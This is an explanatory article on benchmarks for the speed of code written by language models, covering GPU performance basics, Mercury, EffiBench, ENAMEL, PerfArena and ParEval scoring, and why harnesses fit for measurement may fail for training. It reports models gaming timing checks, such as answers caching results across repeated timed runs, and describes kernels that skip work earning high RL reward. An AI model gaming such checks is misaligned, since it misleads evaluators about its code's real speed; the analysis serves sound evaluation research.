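# Benchmarks for the speed of code written by language models, and why measuring speed differs from training for it

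## What makes code fast and how a speed benchmark works

A language model can write a program that compiles, gives the right answer and still runs many times slower than it needs to. Speed benchmarks measure how often this happens and how much time it wastes. Each consists of a set of programming tasks and a harness, a program that compiles the model's code, runs it, checks its output and times it. Mercury covers ordinary functions, ParEval covers programs that divide their work among many processors, and KernelBench covers kernels, the functions that run on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench has become the standard evaluation in its area, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026).

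The same harness can also supply the signal for training a model to write faster code. Training places higher demands on the measurement, and much of the difficulty comes from details of how the harness checks and times code that seem harmless in a benchmark. Understanding these details requires some background on where a program spends its time.

### Operations, memory and kernels

Running time depends mainly on how much work the algorithm requires. To find duplicates in a list of a million items, a function that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while one that keeps a table of the items it has already seen makes a million lookups. For short functions on a single processor core, such differences tend to matter far more than anything else.

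On a GPU, programs for the same task often do about the same arithmetic, and much of the difference in their speed comes from how they move data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* defines a kernel as a function called to run on the GPU. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, which run the same code on different pieces of data. For example, when a kernel adds two long lists of numbers, each thread can add one pair.

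The numbers start in the GPU's main memory, which is large and comparatively slow. They pass through a cache shared by all the GPU's processors, then into small, very fast memories inside each processor, where the arithmetic happens. Results travel back the same way. The contents of the fast memories do not carry over from one kernel to the next, so anything the next kernel needs has to be written out and read back in. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, compares the arithmetic units to a factory and main memory to a warehouse across town, because simple operations spend nearly all their time moving data.

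Whether shipping or arithmetic sets the pace is a matter of division. In the simplified model of NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a GPU can move data for some threads while it computes for others, so the running time is roughly the larger of two numbers:

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

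If the first term is larger, the kernel is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up. If the second is larger, it is compute-bound. An equivalent test compares the kernel's operations per byte with the ratio of the GPU's two rates. On the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, that ratio is about 139 for data in main memory. ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero, performs 0.25 operations per byte, so it is memory-bound. A large neural-network layer that processes 512 inputs together performs 315 operations per byte and is compute-bound, but the same layer with a single input performs only about 1. Very small kernels fit neither description because they leave most of the GPU idle, and the fixed time needed to launch them can exceed the time spent on the work itself.

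### A multiplication and a ReLU, with numbers

An example program multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an A100 GPU and applies ReLU to the result. Each number occupies 4 bytes, so each matrix occupies 67.1 megabytes (MB). NVIDIA lists the A100's memory bandwidth as 1.555 terabytes per second and its speed as 156 trillion operations per second in TF32, a reduced-precision mode that runs 32-bit matrix operations on the GPU's faster matrix units.

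Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, one multiplication and one addition per step, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. Here that is 137 billion operations, which take 881 microseconds (µs). The kernel reads two matrices and writes one, 201.3 MB in all, which takes 129 µs. The arithmetic takes longer than the memory transfers, so the multiplication is compute-bound and takes 881 µs.

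The ReLU kernel then reads the 67.1 MB result and writes 67.1 MB back. The intermediate matrix is too big for the A100's 40 MB shared cache, so it has to go to main memory. That takes 86 µs, while the arithmetic takes under 1 µs. The two kernels take 967 µs when run one after the other.

Fusion merges the multiplication and ReLU into one kernel. Each thread applies ReLU to its results while they are still in fast memory and writes out only the final values. The intermediate matrix never reaches main memory, which cuts data movement by 134.2 MB, or 40%. The program now takes 881 µs, but it is only 1.10 times as fast as before because the speed of the multiplication was limited by arithmetic.

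If the inner dimension K shrinks from 4,096 to 64 and the output stays the same size, the multiplication needs only 14 µs of arithmetic but 45 µs of data movement, so it becomes memory-bound. The ReLU takes the same time as before.

| Inner dimension K | Version | Data moved | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | two kernels | 335.5 MB | 967 µs |
| 4,096 | one fused kernel | 201.3 MB | 881 µs |
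| 64 | two kernels | 203.4 MB | 131 µs |
| 64 | one fused kernel | 69.2 MB | 45 µs |

The same optimisation now gives a 2.9-fold speedup. These times are idealised. Real kernels do not reach the peak rates, and a large multiplication usually reads parts of its inputs more than once. The times also depend on precision. Without the matrix units, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the large multiplication would take about 7 milliseconds. A program that switches to TF32 can therefore appear up to eight times faster than one that does not, but it loses some accuracy.

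PyTorch, the library used for KernelBench's tasks, can run such a sequence in either form. Its default mode, PyTorch eager, launches a separate kernel for each operation without taking later operations into account. Its compiler, torch.compile, analyzes the operations together first and can fuse some of them. A generated kernel that is faster only because it fuses operations may therefore beat eager mode by a wide margin but be no faster than torch.compile.

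### Threads, machines and GPUs

Programmers divide work among processors in several ways. OpenMP is a set of compiler directives for C, C++ and Fortran. With it, a single line above a loop can spread the loop's iterations over the threads of one computer, which share the same memory. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, suits programs that run across many machines. Each MPI process has its own memory and has to send data explicitly to any other process that needs it. Large scientific programs often use MPI between machines and OpenMP within each.

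CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. AMD's *What is HIP?* describes HIP as a C++ interface for writing programs that run on CPUs and AMD GPUs from the same source code. Triton is a language embedded in Python. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) explains that Triton programmers work with whole blocks of data, called tiles, which simplifies memory management and the division of work.

Shared memory makes it very easy to create a race, an error in which threads interfere with each other's updates to the same data. Mattson (2026), in *An Introduction to Parallel Programming*, gives students a program that estimates π by adding up the areas of 100 million thin rectangles. With an OpenMP directive that splits the loop between two threads, the program compiles and runs without an error message but prints 1.854590 instead of π. To add to the running total, a thread reads the old value, adds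 its rectangle and writes the new value back. If both threads read the same old value, the second write erases the first. Adding one clause to the directive fixes the program by giving each thread a private total and combining the totals at the end.

A race does not produce a wrong answer on every run, because the threads may happen to take turns. A faulty program can therefore pass a harness's test on one run and fail it on another.

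In MPI, processes with separate memories communicate by sending messages. Each send needs a matching receive, according to teaching material from Michigan State University, and a process that waits for a message nobody sends will wait forever. On a GPU, threads are grouped into blocks that may run in any order, so code that relies on one block finishing before another is wrong even if it works on the programmer's machine.

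Correct parallel code may still be slow. Starting threads, waiting for the slowest one and exchanging data all take time that a sequential program doesn't need. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warns in its tutorial that, for short runs, this overhead can make the parallel version slower than the sequential one.

### From a task to a score

In the usual pipeline, a model receives a task and writes code. The harness compiles the code, checks its output, measures its running time and divides a baseline's running time by that figure. A formula then combines the outcomes over all tasks. Each of these steps requires a choice that affects the score.

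Each benchmark task fixes the size of the input. In the example above, changing one dimension of one matrix increased the speedup from fusion from 1.10 times to 2.9 times, so benchmark designers partly decide which optimisations will help when they choose the sizes. They also decide whether the model starts with a working program to speed up or just a description.

Whoever runs the benchmark then chooses how many answers to request and how much randomness to allow in them. For ParEval, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?*, Nichols, Davis and colleagues (2024) generated 20 answers per task at low randomness to estimate success on a single attempt, and 200 at higher randomness to estimate success over several. Other set-ups return compiler errors and timings to the model and let it revise, so the result measures the model together with its feedback loop.

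The choice of compiler affects how fast a program runs. In Mattson's materials, a working parallel version of the π program takes 0.064 seconds with Intel's compiler and 0.118 seconds with GCC, a widely used free compiler, even with GCC's optimisation turned up. A benchmark harness has to hold the compiler, its settings and the hardware constant, or speed differences they cause will be attributed to the model's code.

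To check outputs, the benchmark's designer chooses how many inputs to try and how close the answers must be. Exact equality is too strict because computers round decimal numbers, so adding them in a different order can give slightly different results. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran each kernel on five random inputs. The paper notes that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so any such check only samples the possible inputs. The tolerance was 0.01, which the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page calls generous, to allow for changes of precision and alternative algorithms. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system that searches for better programs, used the same tasks with a tolerance of 0.0001, so a kernel that passes the *KernelBench* check can fail this one.

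A speed benchmark needs a rule for when the clock starts. Mattson's loop took 0.064 seconds in its sequential version and 0.052 seconds on four threads, a speedup of 1.2 times. When Mattson started the threads before starting the clock, the four-thread version took 0.018 seconds, a speedup of 3.6 times. Both figures are valid, because the time spent starting threads matters for a program that runs the loop once but hardly matters for one that runs it all day. Designers also choose how many untimed warm-up runs to make and how many timed runs to average. Ouyang and colleagues used 3 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, while *The FM Agent* used 32 and 128.

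Then comes the division:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the baseline}}{\text{running time of the generated code}}$$

Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the generated code's. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the generated code takes 1, the speedup is 2, and a speedup below 1 means the generated code is slower than the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a speedup of 3 over a slow baseline may be worth less than a speedup of 1.05 over a good one. Nichols and colleagues used handwritten sequential programs as the baseline, and Ouyang and colleagues used PyTorch, mostly in eager mode. *FastKernels* (2026) compares against kernels that production software already uses, and its survey of related work describes another benchmark that scores code against the physical limits of the GPU.

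The last choice is how to combine results across tasks. Suppose a model's kernels for four tasks are all correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 10. The average speedup is 2.9, even though the model beat the baseline on only one of them. A benchmark also needs a rule for wrong answers. It can leave them out of the average, count them as zero, or report correctness separately.

The standard measure of correctness is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Rather than draw k answers and see what happens, evaluators generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k would contain at least one:

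$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups made up entirely of wrong answers. If 5 of 20 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is 0.81, so a reader who overlooks the k can badly misjudge a model. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. *KernelZero* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels, applies the same formula to speed by counting an answer as a success only if it is correct and exceeds a chosen speedup.

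### Reading a number and raising it

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. In their survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) identify supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the two dominant ways to specialise a language model for writing kernels after its general training. They also mention a system that uses a third method, direct preference optimization.

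Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen answers. For code, the training data pairs tasks with good programs, and each training step makes the model slightly more likely to produce the paired program when given the task. The speed of the code affects training only through which programs are chosen as examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same task, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To train for speed, each pair can consist of two correct programs, with the faster one preferred. In the basic method, the pair records which program was faster, but not by how much.

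In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers. For code, the scoring procedure can be a benchmark's harness, almost unchanged. The harness compiles each answer, checks that it is correct, times it, and computes the speedup, which serves as the reward.

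The University of Maryland group that built ParEval separates measurement from training in its *Parallel Code Foundry*. ParEval scores models, while a separate method trains them using RL, with a reward that draws on performance tests and on a second model trained to estimate how fast code will run.

A harness might wrongly accept one kernel in a hundred because the kernel skips part of the work and the five test inputs don't reveal it. In a benchmark, this raises the measured share of correct kernels by one percentage point and probably doesn't change the ranking of models. In RL, the kernel earns a high reward because skipping work makes it unusually fast. Training then makes kernels like it more common, and after enough rounds they may be much of what the model writes. A harness that is reliable enough to measure a fixed model may therefore not be reliable enough for training, which changes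 the model to raise the measured number.

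## Mercury and the scoring of ordinary programs by running time

Mercury tests short Python functions on an ordinary processor, where the choice of algorithm usually has the largest effect on speed. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting a list. Two answers from language models each passed 100 tests, but one took 5,714 milliseconds and the other, which used a better algorithm, took 121 milliseconds.

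### Tasks and human solutions

Du and colleagues started from the public problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers submit solutions to an automatic judge. They dropped problems that had fewer than two human solutions, had more than one acceptable answer, or needed unusual data structures. This left 1,889 tasks. They set aside 256 for evaluation, balanced across LeetCode's easy, medium and hard levels, and kept the other 1,633 for experiments in training models to write faster code.

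The evaluation tasks have an average of 18.4 different human solutions each, taken from past LeetCode submissions. Each task also has a test-case generator, a small program that can produce as many test inputs as the harness needs. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of each generator. Du and colleagues used each draft to make 24 test cases, submitted them to LeetCode's judge, and corrected the generator by hand if any case failed. This procedure checks that the test cases are valid, but not that the inputs are large or awkward enough to separate a fast algorithm from a slow one.

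Du and colleagues time the human solutions on the same machine as the model's code and score the model against the range of human times. Running time in milliseconds would be a poor score because it also depends on the computer, the operating system and the Python interpreter, so a bad program on a fast computer can beat a good program on a slow one. Some tasks also take much longer than others, and an average over all of them would mostly reflect those few. The scores stayed consistent when Du and colleagues tested two models on a quarter, a half and the whole of a processor core.

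### The Beyond score

Let R be the human running times for a task and r the running time of the model's answer. The answer's score is

$$p = \frac{\max(R) - \operatorname{clip}(r, \min(R), \max(R))}{\max(R) - \min(R)}$$

The clip function moves any time outside the human range to the nearest end. An answer that matches or beats the fastest human solution scores 1, and one that is no faster than the slowest scores 0. Wrong answers count as infinitely slow, so they also score 0. Beyond is the average of p over all tasks and answers, with five answers per task in the main experiments. Answers between the two extremes get partial credit, whereas KernelBench's fast_p only counts how many answers exceed a chosen speedup.

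In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference, Du and colleagues call Beyond a "runtime-percentile-weighted Pass score". A percentile is the share of human solutions that an answer beats, but the formula gives the answer's position on a linear scale from the slowest human solution to the fastest, so the solutions in between don't affect the score.

The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose four human solutions to a task take 100, 120, 150 and 1,100 ms.

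| Time of the model's answer | Share of human solutions it beats | Score p | Score p without the 1,100 ms solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ms | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 140 ms | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 200 ms | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 600 ms | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

An answer that takes 200 ms scores 0.90, although three of the four human solutions are faster. The fourth is so slow that it stretches the scale and puts every reasonable answer near the top. Without it, the same answer would score 0, just like a wrong answer. Mercury's filters allow as few as two human solutions per task, so a single unusual submission can greatly change the score.

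Du and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that Beyond assumes running times are uniformly distributed, while real distributions are more intricate and may take more solutions to model. If human times were spread evenly between the fastest and slowest, the formula would give roughly the percentile. They also warn that models may have seen LeetCode problems and solutions during training, which makes the models' scores less reliable. They propose to address this by continuing to add new tasks.

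Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied Beyond to 1,000 data science tasks in *DSEffi-Bench* and found the stretched scale in practice. In the median task, the slowest correct solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and in a tenth of tasks the ratio was above 500. On Mercury's linear scale, 46.6% of correct answers scored above 0.95. Gong and colleagues replaced each running time with its logarithm, so that doubling the time lowers the score by the same amount anywhere on the scale, and the median score was 0.74. In the example above, the 200 ms answer would score 0.71 instead of 0.90. The score still depends on the slowest solution, and without the 1,100 ms solution the answer would still score 0.

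Beyond also mixes speed with correctness. In 2024 the leading models solved about 65% of Mercury's tasks but scored below 50% on Beyond. Du and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of inefficiency, because the two figures would be equal if every correct answer were as fast as the best human solution. But the gap can also be larger for a model that solves more tasks, because only correct answers can lose points for being slow. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, before any extra training, was correct in 67.0% of its attempts and scored 48.5% on Beyond, a gap of 18.5 points. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was correct in 45.5% and scored 35.6%, a gap of 9.9 points.

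Dividing Beyond by the share of correct answers gives the average score of the correct answers alone, which is 0.72 for the larger model and 0.78 for the smaller. The smaller model may have solved easier tasks, so its higher average doesn't show that it writes faster code. A fair comparison of speed would use only tasks that both models solved.

### Better reference solutions

A benchmark can avoid depending on the slowest submission by comparing the model's code with a single good solution. *EffiBench* (2024) does this for 1,000 LeetCode problems in Python, using a human solution from the top of LeetCode's efficiency ranking as the reference for each. By this measure, the 200 ms answer takes twice as long as the best human solution, whether or not anyone also submitted a program that takes 1,100 ms. *EffiBench* reports that GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average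 and 13.89 times as long in the worst case.

When each task has only one reference solution, the quality of that solution matters a great deal. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026), which presents a system for speeding up existing code, uses only 707 of the 1,000 problems because the reference solutions to the other 293 each fail at least one of the supplied tests.

Ratios of running times are also misleading when the harness stops a program for taking too long. If the time limit is 10 seconds and the reference takes 1 second, a program that reaches the limit looks ten times slower than the reference, even if it contains an infinite loop. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored, because the true value lies above the recorded one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, criticise EffiBench for treating the recorded time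 as the real one. Mercury counts a timed-out run as a failure, which gives a correct but slow program the same score as a wrong one.

Qiu and colleagues' own benchmark, ENAMEL, tests each program on several levels of increasingly large inputs. On each level, a correct program scores

$$f = \frac{\max(T - t,\ 0)}{T - t^*}$$

where T is the time limit, t is the program's time on its slowest test and t* is the reference's time on its slowest test. With a 10-second limit and a 1-second reference, a program that takes 4 seconds scores 6/9, or 0.67. One that the harness stops scores 0, whether it needed 11 seconds or would have run forever. The harness then skips the larger inputs and gives the program 0 for those levels too, but it keeps the points from the smaller ones. The final score is a weighted average over the levels.

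One ENAMEL task asks for the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The simplest recursive program repeats so many calculations that its number of steps grows exponentially with n, but it can handle the correctness tests, where n is at most 10. A program that builds up the sequence one number at a time can also handle the first level, where n goes up to 30. The later levels go up to 9,000 and 10,000, and Qiu and colleagues designed them to favour faster algorithms that need only about log n steps. If the task had used a single very large input, most programs would have failed to finish and looked equally bad.

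To combine several answers to the same task, Qiu and colleagues define eff@k, the expected score of the best of k answers. It extends pass@k from a yes-or-no result to a score with values in between. As with pass@k, the estimate comes from a larger number of answers, n:

$$\text{eff@}k = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, e_{(r)}$$

Here e₍ᵣ₎ is the rth lowest score, and the fraction is the share of all groups of k answers in which that answer is the best. For example, if four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, eff@1 is their average, 0.43, and eff@2 is 0.68. Mercury averages the scores of all of a model's answers, so its result doesn't show how much a user would gain by generating several and keeping the fastest.

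A human expert wrote ENAMEL's reference solutions, looking for the best algorithm for each problem and then tuning the code. ENAMEL uses 142 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a widely used test of correctness, and leaves out those whose running time doesn't grow with the input. GPT-4 scored 0.831 on pass@1 but only 0.454 on eff@1, where HumanEval's own reference solutions scored 0.455. GPT-4 therefore fell well short of the expert but about matched HumanEval's solutions, so whether its code looks slow depends largely on the reference used.

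### Harder inputs and more languages

A slow algorithm can also run quickly on some test inputs. To find a short piece of text in a long one, a program can try every starting position and compare letter by letter. On random text, most comparisons fail within the first few letters, so this takes little more time than reading the text once. On repetitive text, the time can grow in proportion to the product of the two lengths. Qiu and colleagues found that the tests in Mercury and EffiBench were mostly random and could not expose such algorithms, so their expert added worst-case inputs by hand.

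*COFFE* (2025) automates the search for demanding inputs. It covers 398 single functions and 358 complete programs. For each problem, its builders generated 20 stress tests and kept the five that required the most processor instructions. They measured each test 12 times and discarded the highest and lowest counts before averaging. COFFE's score, efficient@k, also uses instruction counts, which vary less between runs than time does. However, the count doesn't include the time the processor spends waiting for data.

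EvalPerf, another benchmark with inputs chosen to require heavy computation, uses a true ranking. According to *LLM4EFFI* (2025), it finds the reference solution just slower than the model's answer and divides that solution's rank by the number of reference solutions. The 200 ms answer in the earlier example would score 0.25.

All these benchmarks use Python, and most of their problems had been online for years before anyone tested the models. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addressed both limitations. It covers Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go, and its 623 problems come from five programming-competition sites, selected for release dates after October 2023 to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Where a problem had no human solution in one of the six languages, a language model translated a solution from another, with instructions to keep the same algorithm.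 A literal translation may be slower than what an expert in that language would write, which would make the tested models look better by comparison.

EffiBench-X scores an answer by dividing the human solution's running time by that of the model's solution, with a maximum of 1. Wrong answers score 0. The maximum prevents a few extremely fast programs from dominating the average, but also means that a model gets no extra credit for beating the human solution.

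Qwen3-32B ranked first among 26 models with a score of 62.2%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency. But it solved only 70.4% of the tasks, and its correct answers averaged 88% of the human solutions' speed, counting anything faster as 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks, 79.4%, but scored only 47.8%, so its correct answers averaged 60%. Qwen3-32B therefore lost more points to wrong answers than to slow ones, while Gemini lost more to slow ones.

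Speed scores varied widely by programming language. DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly the same share of tasks in Python and Java, 74.6% and 73.2%, but scored 67.3% for speed in Python and 52.2% in Java. Gemini's correct answers averaged 83% of human speed in Python and 53% in C++. Testing only in Python would have hidden most of Gemini's weakness. Qing and colleagues attributed 29.9% of Gemini's slow code to a poor choice of algorithm, 28.2% to poor implementation and 11.4% to slow input or output.

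### Newer tests of the benchmarks and the models

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined whether Mercury, EffiBench, ENAMEL and EvalPerf can detect faster code. For each of 1,538 tasks, they ran an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one 30 times each on the benchmark's tests. The second was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%), including 11 of the 256 from Mercury (4.3%).

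The overall figure needs care because 1,000 of the tasks came from EffiBench, where the "faster" solutions were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that may have failed to improve on good human code. The ENAMEL result is also doubtful. Le and colleagues list 164 tasks, but Qiu and colleagues kept only 142. They also describe a task whose longest test list has six elements, which doesn't fit ENAMEL's large inputs. Le and colleagues may have used HumanEval's original tests.

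Mercury's result is harder to dismiss, because its faster solutions came from the human submissions that define its scale. But in one task, the solution labeled faster only reordered some conditions. Du and colleagues timed each program once, according to Le and colleagues, so random variation could have made it look faster. Beyond can magnify such variation. If the fastest human solution takes 50 ms and the slowest takes 52 ms, an answer scores 0.75 at 50.5 ms and 0.25 at 51.5 ms, and one run can't reliably measure a 1 ms difference.

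In many other cases, the improvement was real but the inputs were too small to show it. Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the tasks without a significant difference and found a better algorithm or data structure in 209 of them. They then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 such tasks, and about a quarter of the improved solutions ran measurably faster on those tests.

Gong and colleagues compare newer models with people, though only on data science code. They report speed separately for correct answers, on their logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 66.9%, and scored 71.7% for speed. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 40.2% but had the highest speed score of the 16 models, 73.6%. The human reference solutions scored 86.6%, but two experienced programmers wrote them to be fast, so they set a higher standard than everyday human code.

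*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a study that finished on 4 November 2026. From 1,973 LeetCode problems, Rua and colleagues chose 99 on which slow and fast human submissions differed widely in running time. They added 10 longer programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection of computation-heavy tasks. Thirteen models wrote one answer per problem in each of seven languages. The researchers timed each correct answer seven times and compared two models only where both had solved the same problem in the same language. A model's win probability is its estimated chance of writing the faster program in such a comparison, averaged over its opponents.

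| Model | LeetCode: correct | LeetCode: win probability | Longer programs: correct | Longer programs: win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100% | 72% |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% |
| claude-fable-5-1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 95.8% | 51% | 92.9% | 57% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% |
| grok-4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% |

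Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the LeetCode tasks, so correctness now helps little in choosing between them, but their code still differs in speed. Grok-4.6 was correct almost as often as gpt-6-astra, but its code took 1.61 times as long to run. Even gpt-6-astra's code took 1.73 times as long, on average, as the fastest correct answer that any of the models wrote for the same task. Rua and colleagues found no set of human solutions that fit all their problems, so these figures compare models only with one another and don't show how close current models are to human experts.

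Rua and colleagues also found correct answers that were fast for the wrong reasons. One Python program from claude-opus-5-5 compiled C code and called it, which made it 64 times faster than the next-fastest answer. Four programs that were supposed to build and examine trees calculated the result from a formula instead. All five passed the output check, and the researchers removed them from the speed rankings by hand. Another 31 answers saved results from one call to the next, so they had little left to do when the harness repeated the same input to time them. A rule that flagged any answer at least twice as fast as the typical one caught only 13 of these, because most of the Java and C# answers to one problem used the same trick. Leaving out all 31 didn't change which models led.

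## ParEval and the scoring of parallel code

Mercury and its successors time each program on a single processor core. The speed of a parallel program also depends on how many processors run it, and a faulty parallel program may give the right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. When Nichols and colleagues published ParEval in 2024, they knew of no other benchmark that tested whether language models could write parallel code. They had called their benchmark PCGBench in the first version of the paper.

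### Tasks and harness

ParEval has 420 prompts, covering 12 types of problem, with five problems of each type and seven versions of each problem. The types include sorting, searching, histograms, graph algorithms, Fourier transforms, and algebra with dense and sparse matrices (sparse ones are mostly zeros). Each version of a problem uses a different execution model, or way of writing and running the code. The seven are serial code, OpenMP, MPI, OpenMP and MPI combined, CUDA, HIP, and Kokkos, a C++ library for parallel code that can run on different kinds of processor.

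Each prompt is the beginning of a C++ function, with a comment that describes the task and gives sample inputs and outputs. The model writes the rest. In one problem, the function has to replace each element of an array with the smallest value up to that point. A serial program can keep track of the smallest value as it moves through the array, but in a parallel program, a thread working on a later part needs results from the earlier parts. Nichols and colleagues slightly changed familiar problems to make copying from training data less likely. For example, the task in one prompt is to compute running totals that start from the end of the array.

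ParEval also includes a handwritten sequential solution to each problem, intended to be optimal. The harness checks the model's output against this solution and uses it as the baseline for speedup, averaging running times over ten runs. It rejects an answer that fails to compile, takes more than three minutes or doesn't use the requested execution model. For this last check, the harness only searches the code for certain strings. A program that puts an OpenMP directive on a trivial loop and does the real work on one thread could therefore count as correct parallel code, though it would gain little speed.

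### The expected best speedup

Someone who asks a model for several answers can run them all and keep the fastest. ParEval's main speed score, speedup_n@k, is the expected speedup of the fastest of k answers when each runs on n processors.

As with ENAMEL's eff@k, evaluators estimate it from a larger number of answers, N, which they order from slowest to fastest. Suppose they then draw k of these at random. Answer j is the fastest in the group only if the other k − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 slower ones. The number of such groups is $\binom{j-1}{k-1}$, out of $\binom{N}{k}$ possible groups. Multiplying each answer's speedup by its share of the groups and adding the results gives the expected best speedup for one prompt. The score is the average of this figure over all prompts:

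$$\text{speedup}_n\text{@}k = \operatorname{avg}_{p}\left(\sum_{j=k}^{N} w_j\, s_{p,j}\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Here s is the speedup of answer j to prompt p on n processors, and w is that answer's share of the groups. For example, suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt. One is wrong, so its speedup counts as 0, and the others have speedups of 1, 2 and 8.

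| Speedup | Weight for k = 1 | Weight for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/6 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 3/6 |
| **Score** | **2.75** | **4.83** |

The fastest answer appears in half of all possible pairs, so a second attempt raises the score a lot.

The formula needs a running time for every answer, including wrong ones, but Nichols and colleagues don't explain what speedup a wrong answer receives. Counting it as 0, as in the table, penalises a model for its errors. If evaluators leave wrong answers out, the scores in the example rise to 3.67 and 6.00. A model that rarely solved a problem could then get a high score if its few correct answers were fast.

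A second score, efficiency_n@k, divides each speedup by n, the number of processors. A speedup of 8 gives an efficiency of 1 on 8 processors but only 0.016 on 512, so code that gains little from many processors scores low. Some parallel programs score above 1, although Nichols and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. For example, if the target of a search is just after the three-quarter mark of a list, a serial search has to check three quarters of the list before reaching it. When four threads each search a quarter, the thread on the last quarter finds it almost immediately, and the speedup is far more than 4. ParEval's search problems produced such large speedups that the researchers left them out of the speed results.

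Efficiency is also hard to interpret on a GPU, where n is the number of threads the kernel launches. In ParEval, that is at least one thread per array element, so even a very fast kernel may have an efficiency near zero.

Nichols and colleagues also define speedup_max@k, which is meant to give the best speedup over all processor counts. But the published formula treats every combination of an answer and a processor count as a separate answer. For k = 1, it therefore gives the average over processor counts, not the maximum.

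A few very large speedups can dominate the average over prompts. In *ParEVO*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) combine specially trained models with an agent that repeatedly revises its programs. They report an average speedup of 107 on ParEval, but 13.6 on irregular graph problems. If nine tasks have a speedup of 4 and a tenth has a speedup of 1,000, the average is 103.6. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten speedups, is 6.9, much closer to the speedup on a typical task.

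### Results from 2024

ParEval's original results cover seven models that are long out of date. GPT-3.5 was correct on 76.0% of its attempts at serial prompts but only 39.6% of those at parallel ones. GPT-4 did about as well on serial prompts and scored 37.8% on parallel ones. The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* (2024) later listed eleven models, with GPT-3.5 still first on parallel code. Its last update was in March 2024.

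OpenMP was the easiest parallel execution model, probably because OpenMP code often differs from a serial program by a single line. GPT-4 was correct on 60% of its attempts at OpenMP prompts. MPI was the hardest for most language models because it often requires a different program structure. Sparse linear algebra was generally the hardest problem type, and applying the same function to every element of an array was usually the easiest.

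Smaller models did much better when they had a working program to translate. CodeLlama-7B's success rate on OpenMP prompts rose from 20% to 52% when it received a correct serial version. The translated code was generally no more efficient than code the models wrote from scratch.

GPT-3.5 wrote correct code most often, but GPT-4's code had the highest average speedup, 20.28. Phind-CodeLlama-V2 wrote the most efficient MPI code and some of the least efficient OpenMP code.

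GPT-4 also had the highest average efficiency, at only 0.13. Nichols and colleagues conclude that the models' parallel code is generally inefficient even when it is correct. How strongly the average supports this depends on how they scored wrong answers, which they don't specify. If wrong answers counted as 0, GPT-4's correct answers averaged roughly 0.34. The GPU prompts probably lowered the average as well. The OpenMP prompts alone are better evidence, since efficiency on them fell quickly towards 0.2 as the number of threads increased. Wrong answers can't explain that decline, because the set of answers was the same at every thread count.

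ParEval's prompts have also served to test models trained for speed, as in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code* (2024).

### Why a passing run doesn't rule out a race

Because ParEval judges parallel programs by their outputs, it can miss a race.

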